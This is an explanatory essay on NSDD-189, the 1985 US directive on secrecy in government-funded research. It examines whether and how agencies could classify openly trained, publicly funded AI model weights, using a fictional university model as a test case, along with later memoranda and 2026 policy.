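# NSDD-189 and the Classification of Publicly Funded AI Model Weights

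## What NSDD-189 says and why it was written

National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189) is the US presidential directive on secrecy in government-funded science. Ronald Reagan signed it on 21 September 1985. It covers federally funded basic and applied research at colleges, universities and laboratories. Under the directive, the results of this research should stay unrestricted as far as possible, and an agency that needs to keep them secret should classify them. The Defense Department restated the policy in memoranda in 2008 and 2010, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

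When Reagan's officials wrote NSDD-189, they were worried about Soviet spies and American electronics. The directive now also bears on the weights of an AI model that universities are training in the open with public money.

### Model weights and classification

An AI model like those behind today's chatbots is a very large mathematical function, and its weights are the numbers in that function that training adjusts. The *Glossary* published by NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, applies the term to the finished weights, the weights of fine-tuned versions, and intermediate checkpoints (copies saved partway through training). Anyone who has the weights and suitable computers can run the model or modify it, for instance by removing its safeguards through further training. An open-weight model is one whose makers let anyone download the weights. The makers cannot recall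 copies that have been downloaded.

Classification is the formal decision that information is Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, depending on how much its disclosure could damage national security. Only people who hold a clearance and need the classified information may have it. The rules come from the classification order, an executive order that presidents rewrite from time to time. Reagan's was Executive Order 12356 of 1982, and Barack Obama's was Executive Order 13526 of 2009. Only officials with "original classification authority" can classify information for the first time, and most officials don't have it. Under the 2009 order, whose text appears in Open Casebook's *Government Control of Technical Information*, anyone who delegates this authority must do so in writing and identify the official by name or position.

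### The fear of Soviet acquisition

In January 1982 Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, then deputy director of the CIA, told the American Association for the Advancement of Science that a "hemorrhage of the country's technology" to the Soviet bloc would provoke massive public outrage. He wanted scientists to police themselves. Cryptographers had recently agreed to show their papers to the National Security Agency before publication. According to Physics Today's *Pentagon lowers heat on science secrecy* (1984), Inman thought other fields should do the same.

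Officials were already intervening at scientific conferences. In February 1980, under Jimmy Carter, the Commerce Department made the American Vacuum Society disinvite Soviet-bloc scientists from a meeting on a type of computer memory. In August 1982, Defense Department staff forced the withdrawal of more than 150 of the 626 papers at the annual meeting of a society of optical engineers, according to Physics Today's *Reagan issues order on science secrecy* (1985). The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, put the number at 100 in a 1988 history. It added that many of those papers later received clearance, though others turned out to deal with classified research.

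Reagan had meanwhile made it easier to classify information. Carter's order had required "identifiable" damage to national security, and officials in reasonable doubt had to choose the less secret option. Reagan's Executive Order 12356 dropped the word "identifiable" and reversed the rule on doubt. It also removed the duty to weigh the public's need for the information, as Menn (1985) explained in *Research Battle Leads to Policy Flip*, an article in Harvard's student newspaper. John Shattuck, a Harvard vice-president, raised the question of when research could be classified in a 1984 report, the year before Reagan signed the directive. He wrote that the order appeared to allow classification "at any stage of a research project".

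### What the Corson panel found

The Defense Department and the National Science Foundation sponsored a National Academy of Sciences study of the problem. The panel, chaired by Dale Corson, president emeritus of Cornell University, published its findings in September 1982 as *Scientific Communication and National Security*. It accepted that a great deal of American technology was reaching the Soviet Union, much of it of direct military use, but found that "very little" of it came from universities and open scientific communication. The panel preferred "security by accomplishment" to security by secrecy. It doubted that Soviet forces could get much near-term benefit from open science, and it expected controls to slow American research and the training of American engineers.

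The panel did not rule out future security problems at universities, because some academics were moving from basic science into applications with military uses. It worried most about the know-how that a visitor gains by working on a project for a long time.

The panel sorted university research into three groups. Most should be entirely open, and some clearly called for classification. Between them lay a small "gray area" where limited restrictions might do. Research could fall outside the open group only if it involved a technology that met all four of these tests:

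- the technology is developing rapidly, and basic science turns into applications quickly;
- it has identifiable direct military uses, or it has both civilian and military uses and involves production techniques;
- its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term;
- the United States is the only source, or the other sources are friendly countries with equally secure controls.

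For the gray area, the panel would allow no control stronger than a written agreement with the university. The agreement could keep nationals of designated countries off the project and give the agency 60 days to request changes to a manuscript, though the agency could not require them. The panel also said, in a reservation people tend to forget, that the government kept its "ultimate power to classify" work it had paid for, as long as it followed the law.

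### From gray areas to a directive

The White House was at first enthusiastic about taking up the gray area. Its order of 23 December, *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), has the same title as the panel's report. The order directed an interagency group to develop a policy for "Sensitive, but Unclassified, Scientific Information". The group's report was due on 1 March 1983 but never appeared.

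The Pentagon went ahead with its own scheme, which it proposed in March 1984. Researchers doing sensitive basic work would send each paper to the department 60 days before submitting it to a journal, and the department could only give advice. For sensitive applied work, the period was 90 days, and the department could change the paper or block its publication. The presidents of Stanford, Caltech and MIT replied that their institutions could not accept a contract that made publication depend on government approval. Richard DeLauer, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, sided with them. He could not work out what "sensitive" meant and feared that contract officers would apply the label to far too much research.

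On 24 May 1984 DeLauer's deputy, Edith Martin, surprised a House hearing by reading a short statement that dropped the sensitive category, so that research would be either classified or open. Corson, who testified at the same hearing, had come to think that agencies were stretching his panel's gray areas so far that a black-and-white system might be the only workable one. But he predicted that under such a system leading universities would abandon fields that the government classified, and officials who still worried about leaks would turn to export regulations.

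Martin's statement was the draft of NSDD-189. It took another sixteen months to reach the president, and for "the better part of a year" DeLauer argued over the wording with Richard Perle, the assistant secretary of defense who led the argument for tighter controls. The White House (1985) announced the directive on 27 September, citing widespread concern that the effort to keep technology from adversaries could cut off the exchange of basic science.

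### The policy paragraph, clause by clause

The directive, formally titled *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (White House, 1985), is two pages long. It defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results "ordinarily are published and shared broadly within the scientific community", and excludes proprietary research and industrial development, design and production. Stephen Gould of the American Association for the Advancement of Science noted in *Controls on Sensitive Research*, a 1986 article in the *MRS Bulletin*, that scientists had not commonly used the term "fundamental research" before Martin's draft.

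The policy opens by stating a preference that, "to the maximum extent possible, the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted." Physics Today's reporter, Irwin Goodwin, treated the first five words as a proviso that the hawks had added, and they are certainly vague, since the text contains no test of what is possible. But Martin's draft, as she read it out, had no sentence in favour of openness, so the universities did gain a presumption of openness, though a weak one.

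Where national security requires control of information generated during federally funded fundamental research, the means of control under the directive "is classification". This was mainly what DeLauer and the universities wanted. An agency must use the formal system, which means finding an official with the authority to classify and meeting the order's standard of damage. It may not simply label results "sensitive" or give itself a veto over manuscripts. Admirers of the directive can overlook that the clause also leaves fundamental research open to classification, so showing that a project is fundamental research does not by itself exempt it.

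Each agency has two duties. Duty (a) is to determine "whether classification is appropriate prior to the award" of a grant, contract or cooperative agreement and, if it is, to control the results through standard classification procedures. This appeals to universities because they learn the terms before hiring anyone and can decline the award.

Duty (b) is "periodically reviewing all research grants, contracts, or cooperative agreements for potential classification."

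Duty (b) requires agencies to review grants after awarding them, while the work is going on, since there is no grant to review before then. This contradicts the common summary of NSDD-189 as a rule that the government must classify research at the outset or leave it alone. Reading (b) as concerning only renewals is strained, because duty (a) already covers each new award and (b) extends to "all" of them, whether or not they are up for renewal. The duty was also not a last-minute addition. Martin read it out in May 1984, and in September 1985 the Los Angeles Times' *President Orders Less Secrecy on Government Research Data* reported it alongside the decision before the award.

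The summary probably draws more on Pentagon practice than on the directive. DeLauer wanted officials to label research classified or unclassified when they issued the funding. In a memorandum of October 1984, he told universities that any exceptional limits on publishing had to be in the contract. By 1986, according to *Controls on Sensitive Research*, the Air Force was telling researchers at signing whether controls might apply, and had pledged not to impose any later if it hadn't warned them. A university could reasonably rely on that pledge, but it was one service's promise about unclassified work and did not change duty (b).

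Duty (b) also has very little detail. The directive does not specify how often an agency should review an award, what should prompt a closer look, or what happens to results already published. It does not expand anyone's power to classify. That power and its conditions come from the classification order.

The paragraph ends by prohibiting agencies from restricting "the conduct or reporting" of federally funded fundamental research that has not been classified, "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes". Martin's draft had protected only the conduct of research, so adding "reporting" was an improvement from the universities' point of view. Most of the criticism was about the exception, which was also new.

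### The welcome and the loophole

Lewis Branscomb, IBM's chief scientist, welcomed the directive as a milestone in his Physics Today editorial, *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted*, and credited a range of people from Corson to Perle. He identified two "outs" for agencies. The first was to classify a project, which he considered a clear-cut process and which would lead many universities to turn the project down. He seems to have pictured this decision being made before work began, and he did not discuss the periodic reviews. The second was to control unclassified information under laws that Congress had passed for that purpose, which he considered subtler and thought needed watching.

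The headline of Goodwin's news story in the same issue was a question about whether anyone would obey the order. He pointed to the covering memorandum, in which Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, reminded agency heads that the policy "preserves the ability of the agencies to control unclassified information" by statute. The relevant laws Goodwin named were the Atomic Energy Act, the act that allows secrecy for patent applications, and the two main export control acts.

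*Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, a 1986 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, described this loophole. It argued that academics had been relieved too soon. The phrase about statutes looked innocuous at the end of the directive, but McFarlane had singled it out and expanded on it without mentioning the need to preserve openness or use the power with care. As Corson had predicted, an agency that could not justify classifying a result, or did not want the trouble, could leave it unclassified and restrict it under another law, most obviously export law. Export law could require a researcher to get a licence before sharing technical data with a foreign national, even in conversation, and officials had been using it against conference papers for years.

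Critics and security officials disagreed about how much the loophole mattered. Critics told the Office of Technology Assessment that the directive had hardly changed anything, except perhaps to spread the power to classify more widely. Security officials replied that export controls did not apply to fundamental research. They had a point by then, because the Commerce Department revised its export regulations in 1986 to exempt fundamental research, using the directive's definition. But under the wording the department proposed that May, a university could lose the exemption by accepting specific national security controls on a project.

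In Physics Today's *Making waves* (1987), Goodwin used the word "loophole" differently, to mean the agencies' periodic review of research in progress. He quoted duty (b) and the phrase about statutes as if they belonged to one sentence, but they come from separate sentences and have different practical effects. A review under duty (b) can end in classification, which shuts out everyone without a clearance. The exception for statutes concerns results that stay unclassified, and any limits on them depend on the particular law.

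### An invented example

In a fictional case, three universities hold a 36-month, $60 million federal cooperative agreement to train an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters. Under this type of award, the funding agency takes a substantial part in the work. In month 18, a test shows that the model is unexpectedly good at finding flaws in software, and the agency wants the weights classified.

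A model like this comes close to what NTIA's glossary calls a dual-use foundation model, a definition taken from a 2023 executive order that has since been revoked. The definition covers models that have at least tens of billions of parameters and perform well at tasks that pose a serious security risk, and it lists the automated discovery and exploitation of software vulnerabilities as one example. The test in the example shows only that the model can discover vulnerabilities. Nobody yet knows whether it can also exploit them, or against how many targets.

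The agency is asking to classify the work after the award has been made and the research has begun. Its chance to act under duty (a) ended before the first month, so only duty (b) remains. The request may determine whether the universities can continue at all. Menn reported that Harvard's rules in 1985 prohibited classified research outright, and the Corson panel found that most universities would not take on such work, while some would do it only in off-campus buildings.

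## How far the directive binds the government today

The agency in the example has to follow NSDD-189, although the president who signed it left office in 1989. The universities probably can't get a court to enforce the directive.

### An instruction from the president to the agencies

Besides the better-known executive orders, presidents give the executive branch standing instructions through national security directives, which come out of the National Security Council. New administrations tend to rename them. Reagan's were National Security Decision Directives, Obama's were Presidential Policy Directives, and Donald Trump's are National Security Presidential Memoranda. Galvin (2024), in *Overlooked Orders*, argued that legal scholars had ignored these documents while presidents increasingly used them to shape domestic and economic policy.

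A presidential directive has no less legal force than an executive order, according to the Office of Legal Counsel's *Legal Effectiveness of a Presidential Directive, as Compared to an Executive Order* (2000). The office, which gives the executive branch authoritative legal advice, was answering a question the White House counsel asked in January 2000. It reasoned that a directive's legal effect depends on the substance of the president's decision, not the document's title. It cited a letter from Franklin Roosevelt that a government lawyer had said in 1945 carried "the force and effect of law" despite its informality. It also concluded that a directive stays in effect after a president leaves office, until a president acts again. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) states the same rule in its list of Trump's memoranda.

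Some White House papers do not bind the government. The Department of Justice's *Status of Presidential Memorandum Addressing the Use of Polygraphs* (2009) concluded that an undated four-page memorandum from Lyndon Johnson bound nobody, because Johnson had not issued it as a directive and people at the time had not understood it to have legal effect. NSDD-189 easily passes that test because it is dated, numbered and signed, and it assigns duties to "each federal government agency".

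A statute overrides any of these documents, so Congress could write the directive's policy into law or abolish it. Unless Congress acts, a president can amend or revoke the directive by signing another document, and can presumably make an exception for a single project. The public might not learn of the change right away, because presidents have kept many national security directives secret for years and the Office of Legal Counsel treated publication as optional rather than necessary for legal force.

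The directive applies to every federal agency that funds research, not just the Pentagon. It doesn't apply to the universities, which may keep their weights private, or to a company that trains a model with its own money. It also doesn't bind foreign governments. If one of the three universities in the example were in Canada, the Canadian government could restrict the copy there under Canadian law, but the US government couldn't use the directive to make it do so.

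The Office of Legal Counsel did not discuss whether a court would enforce the directive. Judges have generally refused to let outsiders enforce a presidential order that neither rests on a statute nor gives those outsiders rights. Presidents now routinely add a paragraph to their orders ruling out such lawsuits. NSDD-189 has no such paragraph, but the omission probably doesn't help a university much, because the directive gives duties to agencies and no rights to anyone else. An official who ignores it is disobeying the president, and a university can complain to the agency's lawyers, the White House or Congress. To sue, it would want a firmer legal basis, such as a statute or the terms of its award.

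### If the directive and the classification order conflict

The directive and the classification order are presidential acts of equal rank, so the later one prevails if they conflict. They should rarely conflict, because the order sets out who may classify information and on what grounds, while the directive adds a duty to consider whether to classify the research under each award.

The ranking matters for late classification, meaning classification after the government has made an award and the work has begun. Suppose a university persuaded the agency's lawyers that NSDD-189 meant "classify before the award or not at all", despite the periodic reviews it orders. Obama signed his classification order 24 years after Reagan signed the directive. If the order lets an official classify information partway through a project, the older directive can't take that power away, and the official could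 still classify the university's weights.

The 2009 order should not be read as replacing the directive. Lawyers normally try to give effect to both instructions before deciding that one has cancelled the other, and here it is easy to follow both. Less than five months after Obama signed the order, Ashton Carter, then the Pentagon's under secretary in charge of acquisition, told the military services that their research awards still had to comply fully with NSDD-189.

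### Rice's letter

Condoleezza Rice, George W. Bush's national security adviser, reaffirmed the directive before Carter did. On 1 November 2001, seven weeks after the September 11 attacks, she wrote to Harold Brown, a former defense secretary who co-chaired a think-tank council that was worried about export controls on fundamental research. The administration was about to review those controls. Rice (2001) wrote in *Condoleezza Rice Letter on NSDD-189* that "in the interim" the directive's policy "shall remain in effect, and we will ensure that this policy is followed."

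The directive was already in force when Rice wrote and did not need renewing, so her phrase "in the interim" need not mean that it would expire when the review ended. A letter from an adviser to a private citizen is also an odd way to set an end date for a president's directive, and it would be unlikely to pass the test that the Justice Department later applied to Johnson's memorandum. The letter's value was political, because in it a new administration promised to keep the policy when many people expected more secrecy.

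Rice didn't mention classification, whether before or after an award. She kept the policy as it stood, including the duty to review awards periodically, which university administrators tended to forget. COGR, an association of research universities, summarised the directive in 2001 as requiring the government to review projects "prior to award", and left out the later reviews. It also told its members that the directive excluded university fundamental research from export controls, although NSDD-189 contains no such exclusion.

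### The Pentagon memoranda of 2008 and 2010

The Defense Department went into much more detail. John Young, Carter's predecessor, issued the memorandum *Contracted Fundamental Research* (2008), and Carter followed it with *Fundamental Research* (2010). The two are nearly identical, and the Federation of American Scientists could not see why the department had needed the second. Both are firmer than the directive on one point. Reagan had written that the mechanism for control "is classification", while Young and Carter called classification "the only appropriate mechanism".

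Young and Carter also gave officials a working definition of fundamental research based on how the work is funded. It covers work funded as basic research, at universities or companies, and work funded as applied research on a university campus. Applied research on campus loses this status only if it is highly likely to reveal the performance of military systems, or manufacturing methods that are unique and critical to defense, and the parties have recorded the restrictions in the contract or grant. The definition helps Pentagon grants officers, but other agencies don't have to use it.

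When Young and Carter restated the directive, they added regulations and executive orders to its exception for statutes. An under secretary can't amend a president's directive, so the longer list is best read as a reminder that regulations issued under a statute count, as do the president's own later orders. An official who treated the list as permission to restrict research through a department regulation that no statute authorizes would be violating the directive.

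In other respects the memoranda made restrictions harder to impose. The heads of the military services and defense agencies had to personally review controls on campus research. They also had to agree that a statute, regulation or executive order *required* the control, not merely permitted it. Carter added that a prime contractor must not pass its restrictions down to a university doing fundamental research under a subcontract.

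Neither memorandum forbids late classification. Young wrote that awards for fundamental research should not involve classified information "with rare exceptions", and Carter's wording was similar. Young also told program managers to monitor the work "regularly" so that the department could take "appropriate action" if "the character of the research changes". Carter gave this task to researchers as well as program managers. These instructions are the closest the Pentagon came to explaining how an official might carry out the directive's periodic review, but they give little guidance because neither memorandum defines "appropriate action". It could mean classifying the work, moving part of it into another contract, or deciding that no change is needed.

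If the Pentagon were the funding agency in the example, the universities could argue that the character of their research had not changed, because they were still training the same model for the same purpose and had only learned something new about it from a test. That would be a fair answer to an official who relied on Carter's sentence alone, but it would not rule out classification, which depends on the information rather than the character of the project.

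### The science advisers

By 2018 officials worried more about foreign governments' ties to American researchers than about what those governments could read in American journals. China in particular was recruiting scientists through "talent programmes", some of which paid them for work they did not report to their universities. That October the National Science Board, which oversees the National Science Foundation (NSF), reaffirmed the principle behind the directive in a statement.

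The NSF then commissioned a study from JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government. In *Fundamental Research Security* (2019), JASON recommended that the foundation support a reaffirmation of NSDD-189. It treated hidden foreign commitments as a problem of research integrity and thought fuller disclosure would deal with much of it. It also returned to the earlier argument about gray areas, warning against using "controlled unclassified information", the government's label for sensitive material that isn't classified, to restrict areas of fundamental research.

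Neither body was in a position to forbid late classification. The board makes policy for one foundation, and JASON only advises.

### NSPM-33

Trump issued the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum* (2021), known as NSPM-33, on 14 January 2021, six days before his first term ended. It has the same legal rank as NSDD-189 and mentions the directive once, stating that much government-supported research "is broadly shared and includes fundamental research as defined in" NSDD-189. It therefore adopts the directive's definition but neither restates nor withdraws the policy that the results of fundamental research should stay unrestricted.

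NSPM-33 requires researchers who seek federal funding to disclose their other jobs, other sources of support and any involvement in foreign talent programmes. An institution that receives more than $50 million a year in federal science and engineering support must certify that it runs a research security programme, which should include cybersecurity, rules for foreign travel, insider threat awareness and, where appropriate, export control training. Since the threshold applies to an institution's total federal support, a large university would meet it regardless of its share of a project like the one in the example.

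NSPM-33 lists classification among the existing tools that the White House science office should explain to researchers, along with their limitations. It contains no rule about when an agency may use classification. Its last paragraph states that the memorandum creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government.

Joe Biden's administration withdrew several of Trump's initiatives but kept NSPM-33, and in 2022 issued guidance for implementing it. In *New US Department of Defense Policy Imposes Security Reviews*, the law firm Crowell & Moring counted 15 specific requirements in that guidance. Because the memorandum does not ban late classification, guidance on implementing it could not add such a ban.

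In a proposal for reforming research security, FAS complained that NSPM-33 "protects the government's money from people" but does not protect ideas. That criticism is fair for model weights, which NSPM-33 does little to protect. Its disclosure requirements might reveal that a member of the training team has an undeclared post in Beijing, but they have no effect on who downloads the finished model.

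### The position in 2026

Nobody appears to have repealed or revised NSDD-189, and the Pentagon still uses it. In March 2026 the Department of War (2026), the administration's current name for the Defense Department, updated the matrix its officials use to judge research applicants' foreign ties. The matrix defines fundamental research "as defined in National Security Decision Directive 189", but leaves out the directive's contrast with proprietary research and industrial development.

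The matrix followed a memorandum on fundamental research security that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, announced in January. According to the Department of War's *The War Department Strengthens Measures to Protect DOW‑Funded Research*, the memorandum aims to protect research from "malign foreign influence" and intellectual property theft. Michael barred research awards to companies on the department's list of Chinese military companies operating in the United States. He also ordered a shared repository of risk reviews and, where practicable, automated vetting of researchers. According to the American Institute of Physics newsletter *The Week of Jan 12, 2026* (2026), the department must also conduct yearly spot checks of every fundamental research award that already has security measures attached and at least a quarter of the rest.

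The spot checks somewhat resemble the periodic reviews that Reagan ordered, except that they have a set frequency. But their purpose is to find foreign money and undeclared partners, so an official could review the example project's entire file without asking whether to classify the weights. An agency that wants to meet its duty under the directive has to ask that question separately.

Some of the Pentagon's current rules seem to conflict with the directive, which allows restrictions on unclassified fundamental research only where a statute provides for them. One rule does have a statutory basis. In the defense act for fiscal year 2026, Congress limited the department's funding of universities for fundamental research in collaboration with certain foreign academic institutions, and let an assistant secretary grant waivers. The matrix bases a wider ban, which covers partners on a dozen or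 so government lists, on department memoranda. The Pentagon could reply that refusing to fund a project does not restrict it, and that its memoranda carry out NSPM-33, a later presidential instruction. The first argument is stronger, because NSPM-33 is mostly about disclosure and contains no such ban.

The same tension exists in the government's own laboratories. AIP's *The Week of Feb 23, 2026* (2026) reported that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had begun to limit foreign graduate students and postdoctoral researchers to three years. The limit restricts who may do the research but leaves the results open. Democrats on the House Science Committee said that no foreign student could finish a doctorate there under the policy. NIST said that the policy was still under development and that it followed a presidential memorandum on national security.

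The White House published its most recent statement of policy, the *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026), in August. Its passage on research security builds on NSPM-33, which the White House credits with keeping American research open while making it more secure. The White House proposes to track the recipients of federal research money more closely, to monitor funded projects continuously "where appropriate", and to write cybersecurity guidelines for researchers. Nextgov's *White House S&T strategy calls for new approaches to safeguard US research* reported that the Pentagon said, on the day the strategy was released, that it had called on 30 academic institutions to review their foreign ties.

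The strategy omits NSDD-189. A president can end a directive by a later decision, but leaving it out of a strategy hardly amounts to one. The omission does suggest that the White House no longer treats the directive as its starting point on research security. An official working from the strategy and NSPM-33 could hardly notice that a presumption of openness exists.

Both sides in a dispute over weights could cite the strategy. Its list of critical technologies includes foundation models (large general-purpose models on which developers build other systems) and "AI-enabled and autonomous cyber capabilities". The model in the example could fall under both headings. Being on the list doesn't make a technology secret, and the list's stated purpose is to guide research and keep the United States ahead. The White House also promises to "roll back over-classification that unnecessarily constrains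 participation". A university could quote that line, though it comes from a passage about getting more experts into national security work and has little to do with publishing results.

Congress has so far concentrated on research partners. The SAFE Research Act resulted from an investigation by the House Select Committee on China. University associations opposed it, and Congress left it out of the defense act for 2026. Members of both parties continue to propose limits on Chinese involvement in federally funded research.

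### Whether the directive is worth keeping

Rice's letter contains the main argument for the directive. She thought open, collaborative research was the key to America's technological lead, and that the armed forces increasingly relied on innovations from outside their own laboratories. On this view, an agency that restricts research loses some of the advantage it is trying to protect. JASON also worried that researchers would have trouble knowing what belonged in any category between open and secret, and that officials would have a strong incentive to enlarge it.

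The critics' evidence is mostly about collaboration. The House Select Committee on China's *ICYMI* (2026) reports that about 1,400 papers based on Pentagon-funded research, published between June 2023 and June 2025, involved Chinese partners. More than 700 involved institutions linked to China's defense research and industry. These figures are troubling, but they are weak evidence against NSDD-189, because anyone in China can read a published paper whether or not a Chinese scientist helped to write it. Collaboration adds the risk that a partner will pick up know-how during the work, which was also the Corson panel's main worry in 1982. The announcement doesn't give the total number of Pentagon-funded papers for comparison, and it doesn't mention the directive.

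At a hearing in July 2026, the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, attributed American scientific leadership to an enterprise "rooted in openness, innovation, and excellence" (Moolenaar, 2026, *Chairman Moolenaar's Opening Statement*). He then called for greater guardrails, according to COSSA's *House Select Committee on China Holds Hearing on Federal Research Security*. Since 2021, guardrails on partners and funding have coexisted with a presumption that results stay open.

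Giordano and DiEuliis (2026), of the National Defense University, pose a deeper challenge in *Fortifying Technologic Innovation in National Defense*. They argue that institutions have too often added security after finishing a design. They want it to begin at the earliest stage of research and continue throughout, with repeated risk assessments, and they name AI among the fields where this matters most. Their approach seems to leave little room for a project that is open until somebody classifies it.

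The directive does, however, permit much of what they want. An agency can assess the risks before it makes an award and keep assessing them during the work. But if an assessment finds a risk that falls short of the standard for classification, the agency cannot impose a lesser control unless a statute allows it.

The FAS proposal would instead direct less effort at university faculty and their partnerships, and more at "risky technologies", including those in private companies. This would make things easier for most researchers, but probably not for a team training a model that can find software flaws. Keeping the list of risky technologies short would be difficult, as Corson found with his panel's gray area.

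The case for a middle category is nevertheless stronger for weights than for most research results. Someone who reads a journal article on how to find software flaws still has to put the method into practice, whereas someone who downloads the weights has a working tool. Many people would like an arrangement in which vetted researchers can use such a model but the public can't download it. NSDD-189 allows universities to adopt that arrangement voluntarily, but an agency needs statutory authority to impose it on unclassified fundamental research.

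## Deciding whether model weights count as fundamental research

The agency in the example may be able to classify the weights whether or not they count as fundamental research. That status matters for restrictions short of classification, which need a statute if the weights are fundamental research. If they aren't, the agency can try other controls, such as negotiating an award condition on who may have a copy.

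### Applying the definition

The White House's 1985 definition covers kinds of research, so an official should first ask whether the work that produced the weights was basic or applied research.

Training a large model is partly research and partly building. A team that trains ten small models on different mixtures of data to see which learns fastest is doing research. When the same team spends months training a large model on the best mixture, using thousands of chips, it is mostly building something. But it still can't predict everything the model will be able to do, and in the example nobody predicted the skill with software flaws. A practical aim doesn't disqualify the work, because NSDD-189's definition of fundamental research includes applied research.

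Agencies already have to label their spending along similar lines. In July 2026 the president's science adviser and his budget director told agencies to shift money towards foundational research and to justify any large expansion of later-stage development (Kratsios and Vought, 2026, *Ushering in a New Golden Age of American Innovation*). They also asked each agency to report what type of research and development its proposed activities were. That label is decent evidence of what the agency thought it was funding. An official who wants to call a project "development" should check what the agency called it when it asked for the money.

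Whether the results are "ordinarily" published, as the definition requires, depends on whose practice is the standard. Leading AI companies mostly keep their best weights private, while academic groups and research institutes often release theirs. Academic practice seems the right standard for a university project, since the definition already deals with proprietary research separately. The definition also requires broad sharing only "within the scientific community". NTIA described arrangements in which vetted researchers get the weights and the general public does not. A programme that gave copies to any qualified scientist might therefore meet the definition, though one that gave them only to a dozen favoured laboratories probably wouldn't.

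An agency can't remove research from the definition of fundamental research by blocking publication and then pointing out that the results are unpublished. "Ordinarily" has to refer to what would happen without the agency's intervention, because otherwise the directive would protect nothing.

University offices often apply a stricter test than NSDD-189 does. Stony Brook University's *Fundamental Research Overview* lists conditions that end a project's status as fundamental research if the university or the lead researcher accepts them, even verbally, such as prepublication review, approval of foreign participants and controls on access to the research. The directive contains no such list, and Stony Brook's list is closer to the conditions in the export rules. Still, a team that signs an award with one of these terms weakens its claim that it shares its results.

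Holding copyright in the weights doesn't make research proprietary if the university gives them away under a licence. A company's contribution to the costs doesn't make it proprietary either. A term that lets a partner withhold the weights as a trade secret is much stronger evidence that the research is proprietary.

The exclusion of industrial work is harder to apply. A campus team can develop products for a manufacturer, so universities can't show that work isn't industrial just by pointing to where it was done. The end of the definition is more helpful, because it describes the excluded work as work whose results "ordinarily are restricted for proprietary or national security reasons". A programme that promised from the start to publish its weights doesn't fit that description well, however much engineering it involves. The agency in the example might reply that governments ordinarily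 restrict tools for attacking software. But the universities did not set out to build such a tool, and for decades academic computer scientists have published tools for finding flaws in software.

### Research result or working product

The case for treating weights as a research result is clearest for models built to be studied. On 30 November 2026 the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit laboratory in Seattle, released Olmicro, a set of five small language models with a common design and training recipe. The largest has 2.7 billion parameters. Ai2 published the code, logs and checkpoints from throughout training so that others can trace when an ability emerges or restart from a checkpoint with a different recipe. Researchers can use these weights as researchers in other fields use data. Outside researchers had already used Ai2's earlier open releases to find gaps in a model's medical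 knowledge and to trace where its reasoning came from.

Unlike a dataset, however, a model can write software. In August, the Department of Energy (2026) asked for open-weight models that laboratories could adapt or use for "immediate deployment", terms a buyer would use for a product. NTIA also pointed out that customising a trained model usually takes far less skill and computing power than training one from scratch.

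Model weights can be both a research result and a working product, so the working-product argument is weaker than it first appears. Plenty of academic research produces usable things, including software and laboratory organisms. The directive's preference for openness covers "the products of fundamental research". Reagan's officials probably meant results in general, but the phrase does not exclude useful results. The argument is stronger when a team has stopped investigating the model and is refining it for customers.

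The directive's presumption of openness applies to weights if they are a research result. If they are a product of industrial development, the directive does not apply, and the agency can hold the recipient to any release conditions in the award or try to negotiate new ones. Even if the agency calls the weights a product, its control over them depends on who owns them and what the award allows.

An agency might also split the project, treating the paper as research and the weights as a product. It could point out that the directive protects the "conduct or reporting" of research, and that the universities would still be free to report how they trained the model. The universities could answer that other scientists can't check the paper without the weights, so withholding them restricts the reporting too. The directive's text doesn't settle this, although its stated preference that "products"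 stay unrestricted favours the universities. If the universities publish their code, data and recipe, anyone with a similar budget could train a similar model, so withholding the weights would stop most criminals but not a large state.

### From experiment to service

Whether model weights count as fundamental research can change during a programme. Suppose the universities in the example finish training and publish the weights. Two years later, they are running the model as a free service for laboratories, with a help desk. The agency has also paid a contractor to adapt a copy to scan government networks for flaws.

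The early trial runs were research, and on balance the main training run was too. Updates made only to keep the service running look more like "product utilization", which the definition also excludes. The agency's network scanner is clearly a product, and the agency can keep it private without conflicting with the directive. NTIA noted that a developer can build a closed, customised system from an open base model in this way.

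None of this changes the status of the original weights. The directive's clause on classification refers to information "generated during" fundamental research, so the origin of the weights matters more than their later use. An official therefore can't cite a service planned for year five as grounds for treating the month-18 checkpoint as a product. By the same reasoning, a company can't make its training count as academic research by giving the finished commercial model to a university.

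### What the 2026 plans promise

The White House has encouraged open models without promising that publicly funded ones will be open. When NSF announced a large award to Ai2 in August 2025, Kratsios said the administration was committed to fostering leading open-source and open-weight models. In their July 2026 memorandum, he and Vought asked agencies to fund scientific foundation models in fields such as biotechnology and fusion, as "shared, pre-competitive assets for the research community". The word "pre-competitive" helps a university argue that such a model isn't proprietary. But the memorandum doesn't mention open weights, and "shared" could mean a public download or an account for approved scientists.

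*NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science* (Stone, 2026), a plan by the National Science Foundation's acting head, divides funding among discovery, translation into practical uses, and research infrastructure. This raises a different difficulty, because the directive has no category for infrastructure. An official could compare a publicly funded model to a telescope, which is an instrument for research and not a result of it. The comparison is imperfect, since AI researchers learn a good deal about AI from training a model, whereas astronomers don't usually learn much astronomy from building a telescope.

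The Energy Department has gone furthest. In August 2026 it launched the Genesis Open Models Initiative, promising open-weight models "grounded in the principles of open science".

### How current programmes fare

The NSF's award to Ai2 is the clearest American case of an open model built with public money. The project is called Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science (OMAI). The NSF is contributing $75 million and the chipmaker NVIDIA $77 million over five years, and researchers at four universities are taking part. Peddie's *Allen Institute to lead $152 million NSF open AI model program* reports that Ai2 will release the models with their complete weights and training data. By March 2026, Ai2's project page, *NSF OMAI*, listed several open releases, including a model built to test a new combination of two network designs. The NSF announced no security terms.

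OMAI probably counts as fundamental research, though its long-term direction raises some doubt. An infrastructure programme funds it, and NSF's award abstract, *Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science*, describes the long-term plan as a "low- or zero-cost service". The models Ai2 trains along the way have a stronger claim to being fundamental research than later versions it maintains for users.

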